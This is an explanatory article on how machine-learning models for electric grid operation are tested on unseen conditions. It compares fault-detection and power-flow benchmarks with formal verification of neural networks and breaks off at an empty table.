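# Testing AI models for power systems on unseen conditions, and setting performance thresholds

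## Machine learning in grid operation and what counts as an unseen scenario

An electric grid connects power plants to consumers through lines and transformers, and its operators must keep generation and consumption matched at every moment. Machine-learning models, which learn the relation between inputs and outputs from recorded or simulated data, now do part of this work. Utilities use them to forecast demand, and researchers are building others to approximate the physics of power flows or predict whether a grid could withstand the loss of a line. Developers usually test a model on data similar to its training data. The conditions that threaten a grid are often rare and often unlike anything in that data, so a good score doesn't show how well the model will perform when errors do the most harm. Engineers disagree about what a standard for testing these models should require.

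### How operators keep a grid within its limits

Grids store little energy, so a mismatch between supply and demand immediately changes the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 cycles a second in North America. The frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes the defences in the order they act. First, the spinning mass of the turbines resists the change, and then governors on the generators adjust their power within a fraction of a second. If the frequency still falls very low, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to keep the power on for the rest.

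A grid needs more than a balance of supply and demand. Current spreads over every available path, and each line can carry only so much before it overheats. Voltages must stay within a band, because they may collapse if they fall too low, and electricity can arc across insulation if they rise too high. Generators must also stay in step with one another, or the grid may split into separate islands.

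A grid within all these limits may still be unable to withstand a single failure, so operators follow the N-1 criterion. It requires the system to stay within its emergency ratings and stability limits after the unexpected loss of its most important generator or transmission facility. Engineers call such a loss a contingency, and write N-1 for the loss of one element and N-2 for the loss of two. According to FERC, operators have at most 30 minutes after a contingency to return the system to a state that could withstand another. Most areas can also withstand two or more simultaneous losses, such as when lightning disables two lines that share a tower.

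*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires each transmission operator in Europe to run a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. Each run starts from the current operating point (the loads, generation, voltages and equipment in service) and the current topology (the pattern of connections), and works through a list of possible equipment losses. On a large grid this takes a great deal of computation, which explains much of the interest in using machine learning models instead.

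### Five uses of machine learning

Forecasting is the oldest of the five. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers were trying neural networks on load forecasts by 1990. The model uses past demand, weather predictions and the calendar to predict demand, or wind and solar output, for the coming hours or days. It supplements or replaces simpler statistical models. Operators can run short of generation if the demand forecast is too low, and they pay for idle plants if it is too high.

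Grid operators already use machine learning for forecasting. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes two such tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), one for the charge of batteries and one for large flexible loads. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead by averaging the results of seven learning methods, and a neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Spain's operator supplies its control centre with wind and solar forecasts from an ensemble of models, updated hourly and covering up to 15 days ahead, according to *Renewable energy forecasting with deep learning tools* (2026). In Britain, NESO credits a machine-learning project with helping to improve solar forecasts by 33%.

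Power flow surrogates are further from the control room. A surrogate is a trained model that approximates the output of a slower physical calculation, in this case the one that gives the voltages and flows across a grid. Each bus (a node of the network) has four quantities: voltage magnitude, voltage angle, net active power and net reactive power, the last being the component of power that sustains voltage. Two are known and two are sought. At a load bus the two powers are known; at a generator bus, active power and voltage magnitude; at one reference bus, voltage magnitude and angle. The solution has to balance power at every bus *i*, which for active power means

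Δp_i = p_i − |v_i| Σ_j |v_j| (G_ij cos θ_ij + B_ij sin θ_ij) = 0,

where θ_ij is the difference in voltage angle between buses *i* and *j*, and G and B are the electrical properties of the network that links them. A matching equation covers reactive power.

Conventional solvers use the Newton-Raphson method, which repeatedly corrects a guess until the mismatches are close to zero. A surrogate is fast because it maps the known quantities to the unknown ones in one pass, but an ordinary neural network has no constraint that makes its answer satisfy the equations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that low error does not necessarily mean a physically feasible result. A wrong answer can miss an overloaded line or show an overload that does not exist.

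*Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2026) treats these models as still facing barriers to deployment, and ERCOT lists faster security-constrained studies only as a potential use. But Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who builds such models, claims speedups of up to a thousandfold. He says in POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that operators today analyse only a few of what may be billions of plausible scenarios.

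Security assessment goes beyond power flow by checking whether the grid would stay stable and within its limits after a given contingency. The model takes an operating point and a contingency, and either classifies the state as safe or dangerous or estimates a margin. Conventional tools run a power flow for each contingency and simulate the seconds after a fault. The model's two possible errors have very different consequences. If it misses an alarm by classifying a dangerous state as safe, operators leave the grid in a state where the next failure could start a cascade. A false alarm, where a safe state is classified as dangerous, leads operators to pay for shifting generation unnecessarily, and they may stop heeding the tool if this happens often.

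It is hard to tell how widely operators use machine learning for security assessment. A working group of CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, surveyed 109 participants, 58 of them system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* presents security assessment as one of five use cases that the group chose for their maturity and interest to the sector. However, it describes them as applications that operators use or could use, so the number of live installations is unclear.

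Fault protection works on a much shorter timescale. A fault is typically a short circuit, such as a tree touching a line. A protective relay measures current and voltage and signals a breaker to open when they cross preset thresholds. Chen and colleagues explain that these thresholds are a compromise, because a relay sensitive enough to catch weak faults will also trip on harmless events, and some faults look so much like normal operation that relays miss them. A learned relay takes in a short stretch of waveform and outputs whether there is a fault, its type and its location. In *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), that stretch lasts 50 milliseconds and holds 480 samples per channel.

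Protection engineers call the two sides of this compromise dependability and security. Dependability is a relay's tendency to trip when it should, and security is its tendency not to trip when it shouldn't. If a relay fails to trip, the fault continues to damage equipment and endanger people. If it trips unnecessarily, it removes a healthy line, perhaps when another line is already out. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* states that operators already use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults, though that does not necessarily include the decision to trip. Research on fault detection still relies largely on simulation. Chen and colleagues repeatedly list small test systems among the shortcomings of the studies they review, and the waveforms in *EvEMTBench* are synthetic too.

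The newest use is language-model agents that help operators, who would otherwise search manuals and screens. These agents are programs built on large language models that can also call other software. They take in an operator's question along with alarms, measurements and procedures, and return written advice or code for a conventional solver to run. The danger is that an agent gives a fluent but wrong recommendation, such as cutting off the wrong customers in an emergency.

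The use of AI in real-time grid operation is still mostly research. ERCOT lists real-time decision support among its potential uses. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that a US national laboratory and Amazon Web Services will test AI tools for grid operators in the laboratory's operations centre, and identifies invented answers as a problem to solve. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities already use AI to set maintenance priorities and forecast demand, but that inconsistent or unauditable outputs hold back wider use.

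### Why a low error on one distribution does not bound another

Write P for the distribution behind the training data. It may be a sampling rule in a simulator or several years of real operation; either way it makes some grid states likely and others not. Let the loss ℓ(f(x), y), which is never negative, measure how far the output of model f for input x lies from the right answer y. The expected error on P is the average loss, weighted by how often P produces each case:

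R_P(f) = E_(x,y)∼P [ ℓ(f(x), y) ].

A held-out test uses data kept out of training but drawn from the same source, and it estimates this number. For another distribution Q, such as the grid's states during an ice storm, R_Q(f) is the same average weighted by Q. An out-of-distribution test uses conditions that P would rarely or never produce, and it estimates R_Q for the Q the tester chose.

The two can be far apart. Suppose one state in 1,000 is dangerous under P, half the states are dangerous in the storm, and a model calls every state safe. It is wrong on 0.1% of cases from P and 50% of cases from Q. Its missed-alarm rate (the share of dangerous states it calls safe) is 100% on both, and its false-alarm rate is zero on both. Accuracy on P therefore also doesn't show which kind of error the model makes.

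If no case is more than W times as likely under Q as under P, and the right answer to a given input is the same under both, then R_Q(f) ≤ W · R_P(f). In the storm example, W is 500 and the bound on R_Q(f) is exactly 50%. But if Q contains states that P never produces, no finite W exists, and the loss on those states can be arbitrarily large without changing R_P(f). A larger held-out set does not help, because it only makes the estimate of R_P(f) more precise.

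### A ladder of unlikeness

An unseen scenario is any grid condition absent from the training data, from another ordinary day to the addition of a new kind of power plant. This range can be divided into five steps.

1. **New samples of the same kind.** For a standard test network of 118 buses, *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) describes fresh operating points, drawn after training, with total-load factors between 0.90 and 1.07. If the training data covered the same band, this is a held-out test.

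2. **Unusual load or weather.** The network stays the same, but a cold snap pushes demand past any peak in the record. RAND warns of erratic decisions in just such emergencies. Simulated data can reach in this direction: *PFΔ* (2025), a collection of solved power flow cases, includes some close to the point where no feasible solution remains.

3. **Unseen topology.** *Loop-OPF* (2026) concerns optimal power flow, the choice of the cheapest generation that respects the grid's limits. On each network its test uses 7 line outages and 7 generator outages, none of them among the 22 and 22 in the training data.

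4. **An unseen grid.** Sanghi and colleagues trained power flow models on networks of 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on one of 500, where training on all three small grids together did not close the gap to training on the large one.

5. **Equipment with new physical behaviour.** Solar plants and batteries connect through inverters, whose electronics limit the current they feed into a fault. A relay trained on the large fault currents of rotating generators may then take a real fault for ordinary load. The same measurement can now call for a different decision, so even the bound with W no longer applies.

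The order is rough. An extreme load on a familiar grid may be harder for a model than a move to a similar neighbouring grid, and real emergencies combine the steps. Difficulty also depends on the task. A grid that is new to a power flow surrogate may be hardly new to a language model that writes optimisation code, because the workflow changes little from one network to the next. *ProOPF* (2026) gives this as the likely reason its fine-tuned model did about as well on unfamiliar systems. Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for several of these steps, so readers need to know which step a test reached and what the training data contained. For example, the training sets of Sanghi and colleagues already contain cases with up to two outages, so an N-2 test of their models is less severe than it sounds.

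### Rare conditions and unlike ones

A condition's rarity on the grid is different from its distance from the training data, though the two are easily confused. A particular transformer might fail only once in thirty years, but a developer can simulate its loss ten thousand times and train on every run, so the training data can cover this rare event well. When a utility connects a large data centre or takes a line out of service for a season, the grid may spend every hour in a state that the training data lack, even though that state is now common. An ice storm that brings down several lines on a grid full of new inverters is both rare and far from the training data.

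Rare conditions and conditions unlike those drawn from P need different tests. Ordinary operation supplies almost no rare cases, so a tester has to sample them deliberately. For conditions unlike those in P, someone has to think of the condition and then build it, because further sampling from P will not produce it.

Standards writers therefore have to decide what a model must show, and on which scenarios, before an operator relies on it. Some would set a pass mark on held-out scenarios. Others want a guarantee on worst-case performance. Others would let the model run only within a stated operating range and use a conventional tool or a person outside it. Still others would have developers document their evidence for each use, without a common pass mark.

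## The case for a pass mark on held-out scenarios

Supporters of a pass mark would test every model on the same cases, kept out of its training, and let operators rely on a model only if it reaches a stated score. Protection engineers already do roughly this with relays. Utilities trust a relay only after a type test, in which a laboratory checks a sample of the design against requirements common to all manufacturers. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of IEC 60255, a family of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Engineers run the relay on dedicated test equipment, and a third party confirms that it conforms before it goes into service. The part of IEC 60255 on distance relays, which use current and voltage to judge how far away a fault is, treats operating time as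 a quantity to measure under defined conditions.

A type test does not require an explanation of how the relay reaches its decision. A learned relay receives the same currents and voltages as a conventional one and sends the same trip signal, so a laboratory could in principle test both on one rig. The precedent is weaker in one respect, because engineers need many more test cases to reach the same confidence in a neural network. They can read the rules inside a conventional relay, which lets them infer a good deal about the cases between a limited number of test points, but they cannot read a neural network in that way.

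### Why published scores are hard to compare

Learned relays have no common test yet, so their published scores are hard to compare meaningfully. Oelhaf and colleagues point out that one relay may score 99% accuracy on an easy task on a radial feeder (a line supplied from one end), while another scores 90% on a much harder task. The group's earlier review of 119 studies found that only 16.0% used real-world data, 1.7% released code or models, and 52.1% did not report how often they sampled the waveform. A utility cannot use such evidence to choose between two products, nor can an auditor repeat the tests.

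The framework therefore lists seven things that a study must state before anyone interprets its score:

1. the protection task, such as detecting a fault or locating it;
2. the physical grid and the range of faults on it;
3. the measurements that the model receives;
4. the time it has to decide;
5. the definition of a right answer, and which cases count;
6. the split between training and test data;
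7. the results to publish, including errors by fault type and location.

Some test details that seem minor can change the score a great deal. In the group's experiments, one method of classifying faults scored 0.745 out of 1 when it was given 20 milliseconds of waveform and 0.982 when it was given 50. Spacing the 20-millisecond samples further apart, with nothing else changed, raised its score by more than 0.22. A pass mark of 0.95 would have little meaning unless the standard also fixed these details.

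The framework sets no pass mark and is not offered as a certificate for deployment. It suggests that a utility or manufacturer first freeze the task and conditions, then write acceptance criteria for normal, degraded and critical conditions.

### One simulated network, 9,022 faults

The group demonstrated the framework on PROTECT-90, a public set of 9,022 simulated fault episodes on a single 90 kV network of double lines. Each episode lasts one second and contains currents and voltages from eight relay locations. The models received 20-millisecond windows of this data, about one cycle of the 50-hertz current. They had to classify any fault that began within the window by type and locate it along the line.

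The measure for fault type was macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for all classes. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that were right with the share of true cases that it found. No fault begins in 89.7% of the windows, so a model that always answered "no fault begins here" would be 89.7% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be about 0.09.

A small neural network reached a macro-F1 of 0.991 on classification, but its average error on location was 10.20% of the line's length, or about 5 km on a 50 km line. Both tasks used the same data, sensors and time limit, so the difference comes from the tasks themselves. Two other kinds of neural network, one of them a large pre-trained model, showed the same pattern. A utility that saw only the macro-F1 would greatly overestimate the network's accuracy on location.

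Removing sensors widened the gap. With measurements from one relay instead of eight, macro-F1 fell slightly to 0.986, but the location error rose to 22.22%. If faults are spread evenly along a line, always guessing the midpoint gives an average error of 25%, so a network with one relay locates faults only slightly better than that guess.

Clipping the test currents changed which model located faults more accurately. The group trained the models on clean signals and then clipped the test currents at 30% of their peak, a crude stand-in for a saturated current transformer (the sensor that scales line current down for the relay). The neural network's location error rose from 10.20% to 24.36%. The error of gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, rose only from 14.78% to 20.56%. Gradient boosting was less robust at identifying fault type. Heavy noise cut its score from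 0.745 to 0.274, while the network stayed above 0.95 under every disturbance. A utility that chose its fault locator by a clean-data score would have picked the worse one for a site with badly saturated sensors.

The test also included conventional tools. A locator that compares synchronised measurements from both ends of a line had an average error of 5.42% on the same windows, about half that of the neural network. When it gave one estimate per fault, after the current had settled, its error was 2.74%. The comparison was unequal because this locator also received the line's electrical properties, the fault type and the identity of the faulted line. But utilities normally know the properties of their own lines, so a model that doesn't use them should still be compared with a tool that does. A comparison of only learned models would have left out the best locator, which is a good argument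 for a common test.

### Why each episode must stay whole

These scores depend on how the group divided the data. Each episode yields about 29 windows, each 20 milliseconds long and starting 5 milliseconds after the last, so neighbouring windows share three quarters of their samples. All the windows from an episode also share the same fault, location and load.

If a developer shuffled all the windows and set aside a fifth for testing, roughly 95% of the test windows would have an immediate neighbour in the training data. A model could do well by memorising each episode's label, which doesn't help with a fault that has never happened before. The measured error would then understate even R_P(f), the expected error on familiar data.

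Oelhaf and colleagues prevent this by assigning every window from an episode to the same side of the split. They also compute the input scaling from the training side alone, so no information about the test episodes reaches the model. Other grid tasks need the same care, because successive hours of one storm, or snapshots of a grid taken minutes apart, are nearly as alike as two overlapping windows.

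Grouping removes near-copies, but the remaining test episodes still come from the same simulator and lines as the training episodes. A developer could make the test harder by holding out a whole line or feeder instead.

### Fixing the false-trip budget first

A single score combines a relay's needless trips with its missed ones. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) measures them separately. The study used PROTECT-90 again, but the task was only to detect whether a fault was present. The false-trip rate (FTR) is the share of fault-free windows in which the detector signals a fault. The missed-trip rate (MTR) is the share of windows in a developed fault in which it gives no signal. "Trip" here means the detector's signal, since the study did not model the rest of the relay or the breaker.

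Every detector outputs a probability of a fault, and it signals when that probability reaches a cut-off τ. Before looking at any test results, the group set a budget of one false trip per 1,000 fault-free windows. It then chose the cut-off as

τ* = arg min MTR(τ), subject to FTR(τ) ≤ 0.001.

Among the cut-offs that stayed within the budget, the group chose the one with the fewest missed trips. It made this choice on a validation set, 15% of the episodes in each training portion, and then applied the cut-off unchanged to the test episodes. It repeated the procedure over five splits by episode and three random seeds, which gives 15 runs per detector.

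Three of the four detectors were machine-learning models: boosted trees, a convolutional neural network that reads the raw waveform, and logistic regression, a simple linear model. The fourth reacts to imbalance between the three phases of the current. It served as a conventional reference, though it is much simpler than a complete relay. The average results on the test episodes were as follows.

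| Detector | False trips, all fault-free windows | False trips after the fault has cleared | Missed trips, developed fault | Missed trips, first window of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.079% | 0.138% | 0.007% | 2.11% |
| Convolutional network | 0.078% | 0.122% | 0.008% | 10.83% |
| Logistic regression | 0.092% | 0.164% | 1.99% | 29.32% |
| Current-imbalance reference | 0.089% | 0.161% | 38.29% | 99.97% |

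The area under the ROC curve, a common summary measure, would have hidden most of this. It is the chance that a detector gives a random fault window a higher score than a random fault-free one, and all three learned detectors exceeded 0.999. But with false trips held to the same budget, logistic regression missed about 280 times as many developed-fault windows as the boosted trees. Holding one kind of error constant and comparing the other is a better basis for a pass mark.

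On average, the runs stayed within the budget on the test data, as the second column shows, but 17 of the 60 runs exceeded it, the worst by a factor of 1.9. A standard based on a single run would therefore have passed or failed the same method depending on which episodes were in the test. Developers would have to aim well below the limit, or the standard would have to explicitly use the average of several runs.

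The average over all fault-free windows also hides when false trips occur. They are rare before a fault and cluster after it has cleared, while the currents are still settling. Each episode contains hundreds of overlapping windows, so small rates per window add up. Depending on the detector, between 11.3% and 19.1% of episodes had at least one false signal after the fault cleared. A real relay might wait for several positive windows in a row, which would suppress some of these signals, but the study did not test this. The unit of the pass mark therefore needs as much thought as the number, because operators care how often a healthy line trips, which a rate per window doesn't measure.

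### Scoring surrogates with two lines out

Power flow surrogates have had a shared test for longer. *LIPS* (Leyli-Abadi, Danan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for models that imitate physical simulations. IRT SystemX, a French research institute, built it with the grid operator RTE and the chipmaker Nvidia. The benchmark scores models on accuracy, consistency with physical laws, readiness for industrial use (mainly speed and scaling to large systems) and performance on unseen configurations such as new grid topologies. None of the models tested in the paper did well on all four.

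LIPS then supplied the scoring for ML4PhySim, a 2024 competition to speed up power flow calculations. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, which used a grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. The 300,000 training cases had at most one line out of service, and the 100,000 held-out test cases had exactly one. The out-of-distribution test had a further 200,000 cases, each with two lines out in the same region so that the effects of the outages would interact.

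For each measure, an entry received two points for a great result, one for an acceptable result and none for an unacceptable one. Experts on power grids helped to set the cut-offs:

| Measure | Two points below | No points above |
|---|---|---|
| Error in currents, on the highest tenth of values | 2% | 5% |
| Error in active power, without the lowest tenth of values | 2% | 5% |
| Average error in voltage | 0.2 kV | 0.5 kV |
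| Six physical checks, such as no flow on a disconnected line | 1% | 5% |
| Power balance, at each node and over the whole grid | 5% | 10% |

The organisers turned the points into a share of the maximum and combined them:

Score = 0.30 · S_test + 0.30 · S_OOD + 0.40 · S_speed.

Accuracy counted for 66% of both S_test and S_OOD, and the physical checks counted for 34%. S_speed depended on how much faster the entry was than a fast conventional solver.

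The winning entry, from Arizona State University, averaged 64.2 out of 100 over ten runs. It scored the same with two lines out as with one, probably because its neural network only supplies a first guess and a numerical method then solves the power flow equations. The third-placed entry, from the University of Toronto, relied on learning alone. It earned two thirds of the available accuracy points with one line out but only one third with two. The second test set was worth having because a held-out test by itself would have shown a much smaller gap between these entries.

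The weights also had effects that would be unacceptable in a safety standard. The conventional solver, whose answers served as the truth, scored only 60.2 because speed was measured relative to that same solver. Another entry received no accuracy points but full points for speed. Its total of 47.65 was higher than the 41.79 of the entry that eventually took third place. It also cleared the minimum total score for prizes, which the organisers had based on baselines that scored about 33 and 37, so they had to remove it from the ranking by hand.

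The cut-offs also meant that the second and third entries received no points on the check that a line cannot have negative losses, even though they came close to the winner. Any pass mark can separate similar results in this way. That is tolerable if the limit marks a real difference in danger, but the competition's limits served mainly to combine unlike measures into a ranking.

*Study Design and Demystification of Physics Informed Neural Networks for Power Flow* (2025), which shares some authors with the benchmark, reuses it on two smaller grids, again with one line out in training and two in the out-of-distribution test. Advocates of a common test hope for this kind of reuse, since later models are then tested against a known definition of "unseen".

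### Familiar cases, public tests and averages

That definition requires only a small departure from the training data, however. IRT SystemX's *Evaluation*, the competition's page on scoring, describes the out-of-distribution test as extrapolation over "minimal variations of the problem". An episode held out of PROTECT-90 is even closer to the training data. Its fault may have a new position, resistance and load, but it occurs on the same lines in the same simulator. Such a test estimates the error on P but gives no upper bound on the error in an ice storm.

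The framework paper includes one harder split. The group trained models on the lower four fifths of fault resistances and tested them on the highest fifth, then did the reverse. The neural network's macro-F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.975 on high resistances and 0.979 on low ones, and its location error rose to 10.33% and 12.34%, respectively. These losses are small, but the data cover only resistances from 0 to 10 ohms, and the faults that are hardest for relays to detect can have far higher ones. Oelhaf and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot make a benchmark representative of a real grid.

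A defender of the pass mark can answer that the test need not be limited to familiar cases. A laboratory could add nearly unsolvable operating points, such as those in *PFΔ*, or a grid the model has never seen. The pass mark would then apply to an out-of-distribution test, and its usefulness would depend on who chose the scenarios and how well they chose them.

Public tests are weak in a different way, because developers can tune their models to them. LIPS includes the tools to regenerate its data, according to the datasheet that Leyli-Abadi and colleagues published with it. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 versions of a model on the same 1,000 public cases, and every version has a true error rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, the luckiest version will appear to have an error rate of about 2.8%. Real versions resemble one another, so the effect is usually smaller, and a larger test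 set shrinks it further. But a larger test set doesn't stop a developer from fitting a model to the peculiarities of a known simulator.

ML4PhySim guarded against some of this. Each team could make up to 1,000 submissions per phase, but its scores during development came from a separate validation set. The organisers then retrained the final entries on their own servers, so a team could not win with a model trained on the test cases. But retraining did not undo the design choices that teams had made after months of feedback on very similar data.

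The usual reply is to keep the test set secret. This suits grid models because a laboratory with a simulator can easily generate new cases for every candidate. Utilities could also contribute fault recordings that they cannot publish for confidentiality or security reasons. However, a manufacturer whose relay fails a secret test learns little about the cause. If it can retry without limit, it can gradually work out the test from the results, so the laboratory has to limit attempts or replace the cases. A secret set drawn from one 90 kV network would also be no more varied than a public set from the same network.

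The easiest problem to demonstrate is that an average over the whole test would let good results on common cases offset failures on others. Logistic regression missed 1.99% of developed-fault windows overall, but the rate was 4.83% for faults between a single phase and the ground and 0.18% for faults between two phases and the ground. The current-imbalance reference missed 98.57% for three-phase faults, because a balanced fault produces almost no imbalance to detect. In the location task, the neural network's errors were largest near the ends of the line.

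A standard can prevent this by setting a minimum for each slice of the test, meaning each group of similar cases. Under this rule, a fast model with no accuracy would have failed ML4PhySim without the organisers having to intervene. The rule would also have changed the verdict on the fault detectors, because the average rates of all four would exceed the budget of 0.001 if it applied separately to the windows after a fault has cleared.

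Stricter limits on false signals can lead to more missed trips. When Oelhaf and colleagues cut the overall budget to a tenth, the share of episodes with a false signal after clearing fell to 1.6% for the boosted trees and 2.1% for the convolutional network. But missed trips rose from 0.007% to 0.195% for the trees and from 0.008% to 0.039% for the network, so two detectors that had been almost level now differed fivefold. Cutting the budget to a tenth again reversed the order, with missed trips at 1.575% for the trees and 3.128% for the network. The limit set in a standard therefore helps to decide which product ranks higher, and a committee would need a better reason for choosing it than that it is a round number.

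Minimums also require enough independent cases in every slice, and they can only cover slices that are in the data. PROTECT-90 contains only fault episodes. It has no motor starts, no power swings and no cases of a transformer being switched on, which draws a surge of current that a relay can mistake for a fault. A detector could meet the minimum in every slice and still trip a healthy line whenever a utility switched on a transformer nearby.

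## The case for a guaranteed worst case

A pass mark, even one with a minimum for every slice, applies only to the cases in the test. Spyros Chatzivasileiadis of the Technical University of Denmark and his co-authors want a bound that holds at every point in a stated region of grid conditions. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) presented what they believed to be the first framework of this kind for power systems, and applied it to security assessment on grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses. An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) argues for such a bound because adding test samples takes computing time and testers still can't be certain that they have found the worst prediction.

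The alternative is to search the network over a whole continuous region with an optimisation solver, which is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula. The solver can do this much as it would search for the cheapest way to run a set of power plants.

### From a trained network to a certificate

Most networks in this work consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). The method has four steps:

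1. Choose the input region, such as every combination of loads in which each load is between 60% and 100% of its maximum.
2. Rewrite each ReLU unit as linear constraints with a binary variable b. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the unit's output h satisfies

   h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l·(1 − b), b ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting b = 0 forces h to be 0, and setting b = 1 forces h to equal z. The solver then maximises the quantity of concern over the region, such as the violation of a grid limit or the distance between the network's answer and the true solution. The optimum certifies that no input in the region can produce a larger value, and the solver also returns the input that produces this maximum.

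The rewritten problem is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers use branch and bound, which fixes binary variables one at a time and discards any branch that cannot improve on the best solution found so far. If the solver runs out of time, its current upper bound is still valid but may be well above the true worst case.

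A surrogate with a single ReLU unit is enough to show the steps. Demand x lies in [0, 1], the surrogate predicts a line flow of

f(x) = 0.9x + 0.4 max(0, x − 0.8),

and the line's limit is 0.95. The unit's input, x − 0.8, ranges from −0.8 to 0.2. With b = 0, the constraints allow only demands up to 0.8, where the largest flow is 0.72. With b = 1, they allow only demands from 0.8 upwards, and the largest flow is 0.98, at x = 1. The worst violation is therefore 0.03, and this holds for every demand between 0 and 1.

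Random tests could miss this violation. Above x = 0.8 the flow is 1.3x − 0.32, which exceeds the limit only if x is greater than about 0.977. A uniform random test has a 2.3% chance of landing there, so a set of 100 tests has about a 10% chance of missing the violation entirely. The chance of finding a violation can shrink quickly as inputs are added. If a violation occurred only when 20 loads were each in the top tenth of their range, independent uniform tests would find it about once in 10^20 attempts.

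For a classifier that labels states as safe or dangerous, the solver starts from an operating point known to be secure and finds the nearest input at which the label changes. Every closer point is certain to get the same label as the starting point. This guarantees that the network is consistent, but not that it is correct. A model that labels every state safe would be certified for the entire region. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine therefore suggests also computing the true classification at the point where the label changes, to check whether the network's boundary is in the right place.

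### Averages, sampled maxima and guaranteed maxima

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) measured how much sampling can miss. Their networks predicted the cheapest generation for a given set of loads, using the DC approximation, a linear version of the power flow equations that treats voltage magnitudes as constant. Each network had three hidden layers of 50 units. For each grid, the group drew 100,000 samples, with each load between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and trained five networks. The table gives the average results for violations of generator limits, in megawatts.

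| Buses | Average over test samples | Largest in all 100,000 samples | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 39 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 |
| 57 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
| 118 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
| 162 | 9.11 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 |
| 300 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

On the 118-bus grid, the guaranteed maximum was 23.5% of the grid's maximum demand and more than 100 times the test average. The worst of 100,000 samples was less than a sixth of that guaranteed maximum. The gap was wider for line limits on the same grid, where the worst sample was 15.6 MW and the guaranteed maximum was 510.8 MW. On the 57-bus grid, however, the group proved that no combination of loads in the region would lead to an overloaded line.

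These calculations ran on a laptop. Tightening the bounds on the units took 3.4 minutes on average, and solving for the worst generator and line violations took another 1.4. Bounding the distance to the true solution is harder because the solver must also represent the original problem's optimality conditions, which adds binary variables. Computing this bound and a bound on excess cost took 25.6 minutes in total on the 118-bus grid. On the 162-bus and 300-bus grids, the solver did not finish within three hours.

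To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed every unit that was always on or always off across their samples, which removed more than half of the binary variables. This shortcut weakens the guarantee because an unsampled input could still switch one of those units. The published maxima therefore depend partly on sampling. A standard would need to require proof that no input in the region can switch a fixed unit.

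The worst inputs lay at the edge of the region. When the group narrowed each load's range from 60–100% of its maximum to 68–92%, every worst-case figure on the three grids it examined fell below 20% of its original value. Developers can therefore train a network on a wider region than the one they certify. Extending the training region is difficult at the upper edge, which matters most during peak demand. The group had not sampled loads above 100% because the problem often has no feasible solution there, so the network has no correct answer to learn.

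### Faster bounds and the price of looseness

The full AC equations contain products of voltages and currents, so the exact problem is no longer linear. According to *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023), early attempts to verify AC surrogates exactly took up to five hours even on small systems.

Researchers have since turned to bound propagation. The best-known tool, CROWN, bounds each ReLU unit between two straight lines and propagates these bounds through the network layer by layer. This gives two linear functions such that L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) throughout the region, and finding the maximum of a linear function over a box takes almost no time. If the maximum of U is within the limit, the network's output is too. Otherwise, the network may violate the limit or the bounds may be too loose, so the verifier can only return "unknown".

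In the worked example the bound is exact because both terms are largest at x = 1. Suppose instead that the surrogate subtracts the second term, so that f(x) = 0.9x − 0.4 max(0, x − 0.8), and the limit is 0.85. The true maximum is 0.82, which is below the limit, but a verifier that uses zero as its lower line for the ReLU unit gets 0.90 and can't prove safety.

Two refinements of CROWN solve this. α-CROWN adjusts the slope of the lower line. Since max(0, x − 0.8) is at least α(x − 0.8) for any α between 0 and 1, the bound becomes 0.90 − 0.08α, and α = 1 gives 0.82. β-CROWN splits the problem where the unit switches on and bounds each part separately, at 0.72 and 0.82. With enough time, splitting resolves every "unknown" result, but the number of parts can double with each unit split. GenBaB extends splitting to curved functions, such as those in the power flow equations.

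*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applied these tools to grids of up to 793 buses. One type of network predicted the voltage at every bus, and the generator outputs and line flows were then calculated from those voltages. The group trained this network once in the ordinary way and once with an added penalty on CROWN's bound for the worst violation. The verifier only checks whether a given limit holds, so the group narrowed down the worst violation by repeatedly halving the interval that contained it, stopping after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones. The table shows violations of the voltage limits as multiples of the nominal voltage.

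| Buses | Ordinary training: largest in 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: verified bound | With penalty: largest in 5,000 tests | With penalty: verified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
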